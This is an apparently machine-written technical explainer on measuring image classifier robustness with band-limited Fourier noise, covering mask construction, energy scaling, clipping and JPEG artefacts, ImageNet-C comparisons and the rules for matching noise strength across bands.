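# Testing model robustness with frequency-restricted noise: construction and interpretation

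## What is frequency-restricted noise, and what does testing with it measure?

Frequency-restricted noise, or band noise, is random noise that varies only at chosen rates across an input. In a photograph, low-frequency noise looks like broad, soft blotches and high-frequency noise looks like fine grain. To test an image classifier (a model that names the main object in a picture), researchers add the noise to test images and measure the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on noisy ones, in percentage points. Repeating the test one frequency band at a time shows how sensitive the model is to noise in each band.

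The basic experiment keeps the model, the images and the strength of the noise fixed, and changes only the noise's frequencies. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They drew an independent random value for every pixel, filtered out everything except the low or the high frequencies, and rescaled what remained to a norm of 8. The (Euclidean) norm is the square root of the noise's summed squared pixel values, and the square of the norm is the energy. On one 32×32 colour channel, with black at 0 and white at 1, a norm of 8 is large, since it means a typical change of 0.25 per pixel.

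Researchers compared an ordinarily trained classifier with two others, one trained on images with added random noise and one trained on images altered to fool it. With noise at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. With noise at high frequencies, it made far more errors than either. In a companion test with single sinusoidal patterns, the ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The frequency of the noise can therefore greatly change a model's accuracy, and change which of two models looks more robust, even when the images and the norm of the noise stay the same.

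### An image as a sum of waves

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites a grid as a sum of sinusoidal patterns, which look like parallel stripes that fade smoothly between light and dark. Four properties define each pattern: its frequency (how many times it repeats across the image, in cycles per image), its orientation, its amplitude (the contrast between the stripes) and its phase (where the stripes fall).

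For an image $x$ that is $M$ pixels wide and $N$ pixels tall, a signal-processing lecture, MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), defines the coefficient for $k$ cycles across and $l$ cycles down in a form equivalent to

$$X[k,l]=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i\,(km/M+ln/N)}$$

The coefficient at a given frequency and orientation is the average of the pixel-by-pixel product of the image and a wave with that frequency and orientation. The products add up if the image contains that wave and cancel exactly if it doesn't, because any two different waves in this family are orthogonal. Band noise is possible because noise added at one set of frequencies therefore leaves the coefficients at every other frequency unchanged.

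Each coefficient is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients come in mirrored pairs, a condition that Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had to build into their single-wave perturbations. The coefficients at (3, −4) and (−3, 4), for example, describe the same pattern, with three cycles across and four down. That pattern has $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ cycles per image, measured at right angles to its stripes. The pattern at (4, −3) also has 5 cycles but tilts at a different angle.

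The coefficient at (0, 0) belongs to a "wave" that is constant everywhere, so it equals the mean brightness of the image. According to course notes from Queen's University, it is usually far larger than any other coefficient. Researchers often leave it out when they compare energies.

The highest frequency a row of $N$ pixels can carry is $N/2$ cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. The limit is 16 cycles for a CIFAR-10 image and 112 for the 224-pixel images that many larger classifiers take. A wave above the limit has the same pixel values as a slower one. On a row of eight pixels, for example, a cosine with five cycles is identical to a cosine with three. Diagonal patterns can reach $\sqrt{2}$ times the limit for a row, or about 158 cycles per image at 224 pixels.

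A single row of eight pixels is small enough to work by hand. Take the brightness values 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, which look like two bright dots on a grey ground. They are the sum of a constant and two waves:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean brightness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two cycles | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
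| Four cycles | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The transform is 0.5 at frequency 0, 0.1 at each of frequencies 2, 4 and 6, and zero at all others. Frequencies 2 and 6 are mirror images because 6 is the same as −2, and frequency 4 is its own mirror image.

We can now add noise to the row. The sequence +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, written twice, is a pure two-cycle wave with its phase shifted by half a pixel. The sequence +0.1, −0.1, written four times, is a pure four-cycle wave. Both change every pixel by 0.1 and have a norm of about 0.28. The test varies the frequency of the noise in this way while keeping its size fixed.

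### Energy in pixels and in frequencies

Parseval's identity guarantees that the comparison is fair in at least one sense. The energy of an image, or of a noise pattern, is the same whether one adds it up over pixels or over frequencies:

$$\sum_{m,n}x[m,n]^2 = MN\sum_{k,l}\big|X[k,l]\big|^2$$

In the eight-pixel row, the squared brightness values sum to 2.24. The squared coefficients sum to 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28, and eight times 0.28 is also 2.24. The factor depends on how one scales the transform. Tsuzuku and Sato, for instance, don't divide by the number of pixels, so their factor is $1/MN$. Anyone comparing noise energies between papers or software libraries has to check the scaling.

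Because of the identity, a researcher can filter noise in the frequency domain, rescale it in the pixel domain, and know that the low and high bands have the same total energy, though not the same energy per coefficient. The narrowest low band that Yin and colleagues tested is a square of 3×3 coefficients out of 1,024, so each coefficient carries on average about 114 times as much energy as it would if the same total were spread over the whole spectrum. One of the nine is the zero-frequency term, so part of this noise just brightens or darkens the whole picture.

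Equal energy also means something different at different frequencies because photographs do not spread their own energy evenly. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, of cells in the visual cortex, analysed six photographs of outdoor scenes in England and Greece and found that amplitude fell off roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore fell as $1/f^2$. Six photographs is a tiny sample, and Field expected exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky, but the pattern held up. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, reviewed later measurements and gave a typical exponent near 2 for power. They found less agreement about the cause. The usual explanation is that the visual world looks statistically alike at every scale, while rival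 accounts start from edges, or from the particular mix of sizes and distances of objects. It remains the working assumption: *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of what vision models encode about frequency, cites it as the reason for making its frequency bands wider as frequency rises. (It calls this a $1/f$ power spectrum. On Field's figures $1/f$ describes the amplitude.)

Natural images have more energy at low frequencies when measured per coefficient or in bands of equal width on a linear frequency scale, but not when measured per octave (a doubling of frequency). Each octave contains about four times as many coefficients as the one below it, but the power per coefficient falls to a quarter, so the total energy stays about the same. Field found roughly equal energy in every octave.

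White noise, meaning independent random values of equal variance at every pixel, has the same expected energy at every coefficient, though any single draw is uneven. Each octave has four times as many coefficients as the one below it, and so four times the expected energy. On a 224×224 image, about 80% of the energy lies above 56 cycles per image. A picture that followed Field's rule exactly would have half its energy, leaving out the mean, below about 11 cycles per image, where white noise has less than 1% of its energy. Relative to photographs, white noise is therefore mostly a high-frequency disturbance.

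### Random noise, filtering and attacks

White noise and band noise are both random, and the tester can generate either without looking at the image or the model. With band noise, the tester chooses which frequencies the noise occupies, but it is otherwise random. Fourier basis noise is restricted further, to a single sinusoidal pattern with one frequency and orientation. A Fourier heat map shows the model's error for every such pattern, with one cell per pattern.

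Filtering changes only frequencies the image already contains. Removing the four-cycle wave from the eight-pixel row leaves the values 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, repeated, so the two sharp dots become gradual changes in brightness. Removing the one-cycle wave changes nothing because the row has none, whereas adding one-cycle noise would change the row. A model can respond very differently to losing information through filtering than to receiving misleading information from noise.

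An adversarial perturbation is noise that someone has optimised against a given model. A common recipe computes how the model's error would change with each pixel value and then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that makes the error worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two kinds of test formally. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small budget. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over disturbances chosen without reference to the model. A band-noise test is of the second sort. For a model $f$, images $x$ with labels $y$, and random noise $z$ of norm $v$ in band $B$, it estimates

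$$A(B,v)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[P_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+z)=y\big)\Big]$$

and the accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus $A(B,v)$. The number belongs to that model, band, norm and set of images. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much a disturbance in the band upsets the output. Whether the model also relies on the band to get its answers right is a separate matter.

The distinction between measuring averages and attacking a model is not perfectly sharp. A heat map shows an average for every cell, but someone who picks the worst cell and uses its pattern is choosing noise to make the model fail. Tsuzuku and Sato did this deliberately and presented the result as an attack that needs access only to the model's predicted labels.

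### Corruption benchmarks

Band noise is a corruption, which is any change to a test input that should leave its correct label unchanged. The best-known collection of corruptions is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Group | Types, and what they imitate |
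| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera approaching fast) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice on the lens), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic (stretching of small regions), pixelation (enlarging a small image), JPEG compression |

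The benchmark also has one spare type per group, for a total of 19, and smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C for the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10. However, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the benchmark paper, reported that results on 32×32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

None of the 15 types is designed to stay within a frequency band, but each has its own spectrum, which one can compute from the corrupted image minus the clean one. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models from the inside, uses all 19 ImageNet-C types but leaves out the highest severity because it alters the images too drastically. The same concern applies to any corruption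 test, including those with band noise, because a label means little once the image is unrecognisable.

### Origins

The method came from the study of hearing. In 1940 the physicist Harvey Fletcher described experiments in which listeners tried to detect a tone inside a band of noise centred on it. Widening the band made the tone harder to hear until the band reached a certain width, called the critical band. Noise added beyond that width fell outside the ear's filter for the tone and made no further difference. A review at the Acoustical Society of America's 1995 meeting judged this influential experiment rather insensitive. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied noise masking to vision and used it to find the band of spatial frequencies through which people recognise letters. Machine learning researchers started from different problems.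 Tsuzuku and Sato started from adversarial perturbations and the mathematics of convolution, the sliding-filter operation inside most image classifiers of the time, and measured how often single waves changed a network's predictions. Yin and colleagues started from the corruption benchmarks of 2019 and wanted to know why training on noisy images helped with some corruptions but hurt with fog and contrast. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, connected the two lines of research by giving 14 people and 76 neural networks a masking task like Solomon and Pelli's, with photographs in place of letters.

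## How is noise confined to a chosen frequency band?

Band noise starts as white noise. The tester draws a random value for every pixel, takes the Fourier transform, sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero and transforms back. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, a comparison of convolutional networks with transformers (models that pass information between all parts of an image by a mechanism called attention), write this in one line:

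$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

The clean image is $x_0$, the random noise is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The mask $M_f$ is a grid with ones for the coefficients inside the band and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) use this formula in *The Shape of Events* to test image classifiers trained partly on data from cameras that record only changes in brightness.

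As written, the formula has no step that sets the strength of the noise. A mask that passes more coefficients passes more energy, so a large band gets stronger noise than a small one. Yin and colleagues rescale the filtered noise to a fixed norm before adding it. With that step, and with a check at the end, the procedure is:

```
for each colour channel c:
    z = Gaussian noise, one value per pixel
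    Z = FFT2(z) * mask            # needs mask[k,l] == mask[-k,-l]
    z = real part of inverse FFT2(Z)
    z = v * z / norm(z)           # v is the target norm
    noisy[c] = clip(image[c] + z, 0, 1)

d = noisy - image                 # the noise really added
report norm(d) and the share of its energy inside the mask
```

Rescaling has to come after masking, because the mask removes energy. The mask itself is easy to misplace, because most software libraries put frequency zero in the corner of the grid, while people usually draw spectra with it in the centre. A tester who marks a small square in the centre and forgets to shift it selects the highest frequencies instead of the lowest.

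### A worked example at 32×32 pixels

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore 1,024 coefficients. The table groups them by the larger of their horizontal and vertical cycle counts, ignoring signs, which gives square rings around frequency zero.

| Larger cycle count | Coefficients | Share of white-noise energy | Multiplier for a norm of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
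| 1 | 8 | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| 3 to 4 | 56 | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| 5 to 8 | 208 | 20.3% | 0.55 |
| 9 to 16 | 735 | 71.8% | 0.30 |

The top octave contains almost three quarters of the coefficients. The first two rows together make up the 3×3 square that Yin and colleagues use as their lowest band. If the original noise has a standard deviation of 1, the expected energy after filtering equals the number of coefficients the filter keeps. The last column gives the factor that typically scales the noise in each band to a norm of 8.

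Yin and colleagues set the norm of the noise to 8 in each channel separately, which is a root-mean-square change of $8/\sqrt{1024}=0.25$ per pixel. The norm over all three channels is $8\sqrt{3}$, or about 13.9, so a reported norm is hard to interpret without knowing which pixels it covers.

With only nine coefficients, two draws of noise can look quite different. Mean brightness accounts for a ninth of the energy (about 11%) on average, which shifts the whole channel by about 0.08. But that share has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so in some draws the noise is mostly a change in brightness and in others it is nearly all blotches. Draws from the top octave are much more alike. Using fresh noise for every image averages over this variation. Reusing one draw for the whole test set would be risky in a low band.

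### One frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map needs noise at a single frequency and orientation. Yin and colleagues construct it as

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $X$ is the image, $v$ is the norm of the noise, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $U_{i,j}$ is a real sinusoidal pattern with a norm of 1. Its transform is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and the mirrored position. For an image $M$ pixels wide and $N$ tall, such a pattern has the form

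$$U_{i,j}[m,n]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{MN}}\;\cos\!\Big(2\pi\big(\tfrac{im}{M}+\tfrac{jn}{N}\big)+\varphi\Big)$$

apart from the few frequencies that are their own mirror image, which need a different constant. Here $\varphi$ is the phase. The norm of 4 that Yin and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 heat maps gives stripes that reach 0.18 above and below the original pixel values. Their norm of 15.7 on 224-pixel ImageNet images gives about 0.10.

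Once $\varphi$ is fixed, the random sign $r$ produces only two versions of the noise, the pattern and its negative. Other phases can have a different effect. Take the eight-pixel row of two bright dots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, repeated, and add a two-cycle wave with a peak of 0.2. The norm of the wave is 0.4 in every case:

| Wave added | First four pixels | Appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaks on the dots | 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Two brighter dots |
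| The negative of that wave | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | Four faint dots |
| The wave moved by a quarter of a cycle | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Two ramps |

A test with $rvU$ at this phase covers the first two rows but never the third. Band noise draws a new phase for every mirrored pair of coefficients, so over many images it covers every row. Narrowing the mask to a single mirrored pair tests one frequency while still varying the phase, because the rescaled noise is then a sinusoid of fixed strength and random phase.

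Tsuzuku and Sato also fix the phase, and they use no random sign. Their algorithm weights a complex wave by $1+\sqrt{-1}$ and its mirror image by $1-\sqrt{-1}$, which shifts the stripes an eighth of a cycle from a plain cosine. Swapping the two mirrored positions moves the stripes by a quarter of a cycle, so mirrored cells in their heat maps are separate measurements at two phases.

Testing single waves also takes a lot of computation. The ImageNet heat maps of Yin and colleagues cover a 63×63 square of frequencies and average over the whole validation set of 50,000 images. Even without mirrored duplicates, that requires about 2,000 patterns and 100 million classifications per model. The sweep of Kihara and colleagues has eleven bands, which requires only 550,000 classifications, but it averages over orientation and over every frequency in the band.

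In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed patterns, without any photograph underneath, to language models that accept images, and asked whether a pattern was present. They used filtered noise instead of plain gratings (single waves) because a grating is regular and predictable, so a model's answer might depend on peculiarities of that one image. They generated 25 independent noise samples for each combination of frequency and contrast.

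### The shape of the mask

The simplest mask is a square. For low-frequency noise, Yin and colleagues keep a square of width $B$ centred on frequency zero. The square's corners are further from its centre than its sides are. With $B=15$ on a 32×32 image, it includes the pattern with 7 cycles across and 7 down, which has 9.9 cycles measured at right angles to its stripes, but excludes plain vertical stripes with 8 cycles.

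The high-frequency mask is also a square of width $B$, but it is centred on the highest frequency, 16 cycles in both directions. A coefficient therefore passes only if both of its cycle counts are close enough to 16. The finest vertical stripes have 16 cycles across and none down, so the mask excludes them at every width up to 31. At width 31, it passes 961 of the 1,024 coefficients, including a very coarse diagonal pattern with one cycle in each direction, but still no purely vertical or horizontal stripes. High-frequency noise in this experiment thus consists of fine diagonal and checkerboard-like texture, especially when the band is narrow. I would not assume that a model responds to fine vertical stripes in the same way.

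Park and Kim use a window of fixed width that moves from low to high frequencies. They express frequency as a fraction of $\pi$, the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent, and set the window's width to $0.1\pi$. Kihara and colleagues use a square ring of the same width, centred in turn on 0, $0.05\pi$, $0.15\pi$ and so on up to $0.95\pi$. On a 224-pixel image, $0.1\pi$ is 11.2 cycles. The ring centred on $0.15\pi$ runs from 11.2 to 22.4 cycles along each axis, which is exactly an octave, while the ring centred on $0.95\pi$ runs from 100.8 to 112, less than a sixth of an octave. The highest ring also contains about 19 times as many coefficients as the one centred on $0.05\pi$, so without rescaling its noise has about 19 times the energy.

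Kihara and colleagues report that accuracy drops shrank roughly a hundredfold when they replaced the square ring with a circular one and halved the noise magnitude from 0.2 to 0.1. A circular ring has about 79% as many coefficients as a square ring with the same limits, so if nothing rescales the noise, the two changes together should leave about a fifth of the energy. That could still make the drops a hundred times smaller, because accuracy may barely change under weak noise and then fall steeply as the noise gets stronger. But because they changed both settings at once, the result does not show how much each contributed. They conclude that band-noise results are comparable only within one fixed protocol.

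Subramanian and colleagues instead used octave-wide bands, which have roughly equal energy in a typical photograph. They matched seven bands to the levels of a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into layers of detail by repeatedly blurring and shrinking it and keeping what each blurring removes. The band centres start at 1.75 cycles per image and double from each band to the next.

The paper gives the centre of the top band as 112 cycles per image in one place and 128 in another, and an appendix describes the band as running from 112 to 224. Above 112 cycles, a 224-pixel image can hold only diagonal patterns, up to about 158. The finest level of a Laplacian pyramid is not limited to diagonal patterns and extends well below 112 cycles, so it is safest to read the top band's label as "the finest level" and not rely on the exact numbers.

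Masks made only of ones and zeros have hard edges. A soft mask also has intermediate values, so the noise fades out near the limits of the band. Hard masks make it easy to state which frequencies the noise contains. If they cover the whole spectrum without overlapping, the bands also add up to the original white noise. Kihara and colleagues use this to split Gaussian noise into five bands, with cuts at $0.1\pi$, $0.3\pi$, $0.6\pi$ and $0.85\pi$. With square masks, the bands would hold 1%, 8%, 27%, 36% and 28% of the energy.

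A hard edge leaves faint ripples in the noise, so the value at one pixel is correlated with values at distant pixels. Soft edges keep these correlations more local, but neighbouring bands then overlap, and a model's weakness at one frequency can show up in two bands. In the extreme case, every coefficient has its own weight. Yin and colleagues built their "fog noise" this way, giving each coefficient a random value whose typical size matched that of the fog corruption at the same frequency.

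### Noise in colour

In a colour image, the tester can add the same noise to all three channels or draw new noise for each. Shared noise looks grey, while separate noise adds patches of colour and, in a low band, can tint the whole picture. Yin and colleagues draw band noise separately for each channel, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato add the same wave to all three.

Using the same noise in all three colour channels and using separate noise in each differ in strength as well as appearance. A standard formula for brightness weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. Independent noise in the three channels partly cancels in this sum, so brightness receives only about 45% of the energy that shared noise of the same norm would give it. The rest goes into differences between the colours. A model that mostly uses brightness would therefore look more robust under separate noise, even though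 the norm in every channel is the same.

Yin and colleagues state that they perturb every channel independently when they add single waves. If that means a separate random sign for each channel, the three signs agree in a quarter of the images, and the other three quarters have coloured stripes. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by converting their photographs to greyscale, because they considered noise "ill-defined for color images". Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also used grey patterns, which they converted to three channels for the models.

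### Checking what reaches the model

A perfect mask does not guarantee that the model receives noise in the right band. Later steps can remove energy or move it to other frequencies. To check, one takes the noisy image exactly as the model receives it and subtracts the clean image after the same processing. If the difference is $d$ and its transform is $D$, the share of energy inside the band $B$ is

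$$s=\frac{\sum_{(k,l)\in B}|D[k,l]|^2}{\sum_{k,l}|D[k,l]|^2}$$

The other number to report is the norm of $d$, for comparison with the target. Yin and colleagues compute a similar ratio for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C by passing the difference between the corrupted and clean images through a high-pass filter and dividing the remaining energy by the total. The same few lines of code can be used to check band noise.

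**Asymmetric masks.** In a real image, the two coefficients in each mirrored pair are complex conjugates. A mask that keeps only one of them therefore produces complex numbers, which are not valid pixel values. Taking the real part restores the missing coefficient but leaves the pattern with half the intended amplitude, and so a quarter of the energy. Rescaling the noise corrects its total energy, but the affected patterns remain too weak relative to the others. This error is easy to make with a square mask of even width. A width of 4, for example, covers frequencies from −2 to 1 and so includes −2 without 2. Yin and colleagues specify odd widths for their filters, such as 15, 27 and 31.

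Taking the absolute value is worse than taking the real part because it can move all of the energy away from the original frequency without changing the norm. For example, it turns the two-cycle wave 0.2, 0, −0.2, 0 into 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0, which is a constant 0.1 plus a four-cycle wave.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so software clips any value outside that range. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, this affects about 5% of mid-grey pixels, 21% of pixels with a brightness of 0.2, and half of all black pixels. Clipping therefore removes the most noise from the darkest and brightest parts of the image, which makes the remaining noise depend on the image.

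In the eight-pixel row, adding the two-cycle wave 0.4, 0, −0.4, 0 to the dots changes the first four pixels to 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0.4. Clipping lowers the 1.2 to 1.0, so the noise actually added is 0.2, 0, −0.4, 0, with 79% of the intended norm. It consists of a two-cycle wave with a peak of 0.3, a four-cycle wave with a peak of 0.05, and a slight darkening of the whole row. The two-cycle wave has 90% of the added noise's energy, and the other 10% is outside the band.

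Subramanian and colleagues first reduced the images to 20% of their original contrast to leave room for the noise. If the reduction is centred on mid-grey, every pixel starts between 0.4 and 0.6 and can change by at least 0.4 before it clips. Their strongest noise had a nominal standard deviation of 0.16. At that strength, they still found two images with 20 clipped pixels in the highest band. They tried adjusting those images to fit the noise, recognised that this amounts to clipping, and used a Fourier analysis to confirm that the noise was in the intended band.

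With so little clipping, the quoted standard deviation of 0.16 may describe the noise before filtering, in which case the networks received weaker noise. Gaussian noise that still had that standard deviation after filtering would clip about 90 pixels in every 224×224 image, even a uniformly mid-grey one.

Reducing the contrast cuts the energy of the image's own variations to a twenty-fifth, so the same noise is much stronger in comparison. It also gives the networks pictures unlike those they trained on. Of 88 available networks, 12 classified fewer than half of the grey, low-contrast images correctly before any noise was added, so the researchers excluded them. For the other 76, the changes in colour and contrast made little difference to accuracy.

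An image file with 8 bits per channel can store only 256 levels, so saving it rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255. The error is typically about 0.001 per pixel and spreads over all frequencies. This is negligible beside noise of 0.25, but rounding can erase very weak noise. If the clean image's pixel values are already multiples of 1/255, rounding removes any single wave with a peak below half a step, which on one 224×224 channel corresponds to a norm below about 0.3.

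Classifiers often come with a preprocessing step that shrinks the image to 256 pixels and crops it to the central 224. Noise added before this step is resized and cropped with the image. A wave with 56 cycles across 256 pixels has 49 cycles in the crop. A wave with 50 cycles has 43.75, which is not a whole number, so the crop's Fourier transform spreads its energy over neighbouring frequencies and blurs the edge of the noise band, even if the mask has a sharp cutoff.

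Shrinking a whole image from 256 to 224 pixels keeps the number of cycles per image but lowers the most cycles a row can hold from 128 to 112. A wave with 120 cycles then disappears if the software smooths the image first. Otherwise, it appears as a wave with 104 cycles. The norm also falls because there are fewer pixels. A coarse pattern with a norm of 16 before shrinking has a norm of about 14 afterwards. Subramanian and colleagues resized and cropped the images before adding the noise. That order is impossible with a service that resizes every image it receives. The finest patterns of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues were at the limit of a 256-pixel image, so they would be lost in any shrinking.

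The last step before the network is usually normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. This changes the scale of the noise but not its frequencies. For ImageNet models the divisor is roughly 0.23, so noise with a norm of 8 in normalised units has a norm of less than 2 in pixel units. In their adversarial tests, Kihara and colleagues built the normalisation into the model so that a given budget allowed the same change in pixel values for every network. Normalisation cannot simply be left out. When Subramanian and colleagues tried this, only 20 of the 76 networks scored above 50% even without noise.

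### JPEG files and ImageNet-C

JPEG compression does more damage than rounding. It divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of cosine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for fine detail. This can erase weak high-frequency noise, and it adds new patterns tied to the blocks.

The best evidence that this matters comes from ImageNet-C and its public JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of the image classifier InceptionV3, one trained normally and one also trained on images with Gaussian noise. They tested both on the public files and on corrupted images that they created in memory with the benchmark's own code, without saving them. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

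| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |

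On Gaussian noise, the ordinary model's accuracy was about 4 points lower with the JPEG files than with uncompressed images, and the noise-trained model's was 27 points lower. Training on noise therefore appears to improve accuracy by 27 points on the uncompressed images but by only 4 on the JPEG files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained model's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images. Ford and colleagues attribute the loss to compression artefacts. The noise-trained model probably lost more because it had learned to ignore noise that is independent at every pixel, and noise is no longer independent after compression.

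Testing on the JPEG files can also hide a weakness. On the most severe fog, the noise-trained model was 11 points worse than the ordinary one in memory but less than 3 points worse on the files. On the mildest contrast corruption, the order of the two models reversed. Ford and colleagues report overall averages of 52.6% in memory and 42.7% on JPEGs for the noise-trained model, but these are not directly comparable because software problems kept motion blur, snow and frost out of the in-memory test.

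Yin and colleagues ran their ImageNet-C tests in memory, on 12 of the 15 corruption types, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with results from the public files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tests most corruptions both in memory and as compressed files on disk, and confirms that compression can change accuracy substantially. However, its in-memory versions use custom GPU code, which could account for part of any gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also tests both versions and sometimes finds significant discrepancies between them.

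CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files are plain arrays of pixel values. For band noise, the simplest solution is to generate the noise in memory and record the random seed. A tester who has to store the images can use a lossless format such as PNG, as Kihara and colleagues did for their outline and silhouette images. The only remaining error then comes from rounding to 8 bits.

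## How strong should the noise be in each band?

Once the noise reliably stays in its band, the tester has to decide how much to add. Comparing bands is fair only if the noise is equally strong in each, but "equally strong" can mean at least five different things.

| Rule | What stays the same in every band | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal norm | The energy of the noise | Which band does the most damage per unit of energy? |
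| Equal largest change | The biggest change to any one pixel | Which band does the most damage within a limit on each pixel? |
| Equal signal-to-noise ratio | The image's energy in the band divided by the noise's | Where does the model suffer most when noise covers the image's own content to the same degree? |
| Equal visibility | How noticeable the noise is to people | Where does the model do worse than the look of the image suggests? |
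| Equal damage to a reference model | The accuracy of one chosen model | How does another model differ from the reference? |

Norms, pixel changes and energy ratios follow from a formula. Visibility and damage need measurements on people or on a model.

### How the rule can reverse the finding

Suppose an image has a norm of 10 in its low band and 1 in its high band, so its energies there are 100 and 1. Noise with a norm of 2 has an energy of 4. If the tester adds it to the low band, the signal-to-noise ratio within that band is 100/4 = 25. In the high band it is 1/4 = 0.25, so the noise has four times the energy of the detail it covers. Getting a ratio of 1 in both bands takes noise of norm 10 in the low band and norm 1 in the high band. For any target ratio $R$, the norm is

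$$v_B=\frac{\lVert x_B\rVert}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $x_B$ is the part of the image inside band $B$.

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and every test image has these two norms. The ratios in the table are signal-to-noise ratios within the band.

| Norm of the noise | Accuracy, low band | Ratio, low band | Accuracy, high band | Ratio, high band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
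| 1 | 90% | 100 | 85% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 25 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 75% | 4 | 25% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 40% | 1 | 10% | 0.01 |

With a norm of 2 in each band, the model loses 2 points to low-frequency noise and 30 to high-frequency noise, so it looks fragile at high frequencies. With a ratio of 1 in each band, the same model loses 50 points to low-frequency noise and 5 to high-frequency noise, so it looks fragile at low frequencies. Both conclusions are true. High-frequency noise does more damage when the two bands receive equal noise energy, but low-frequency noise does more damage when the noise in each band is as strong as the image's own content there.

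A signal-to-noise ratio over the whole spectrum doesn't help here, because keeping it constant is the same as using the equal-norm rule. For noise of norm 2, the ratio is 101/4, or about 25, whichever band holds the noise.

The choice of rule matters most for claims about which frequencies a single model is weak at. Yin and colleagues gave all three of their CIFAR-10 classifiers the same noise, so the differences between classifiers within a band don't depend on how they matched the bands, but the shape of each heat map does. Each map uses the same noise norm in every cell. Photographs have much less energy per coefficient at high frequencies, so the signal-to-noise ratio is far lower towards the edge of the map than near its centre. This may account for some of the ordinary classifier's sensitivity to high frequencies.

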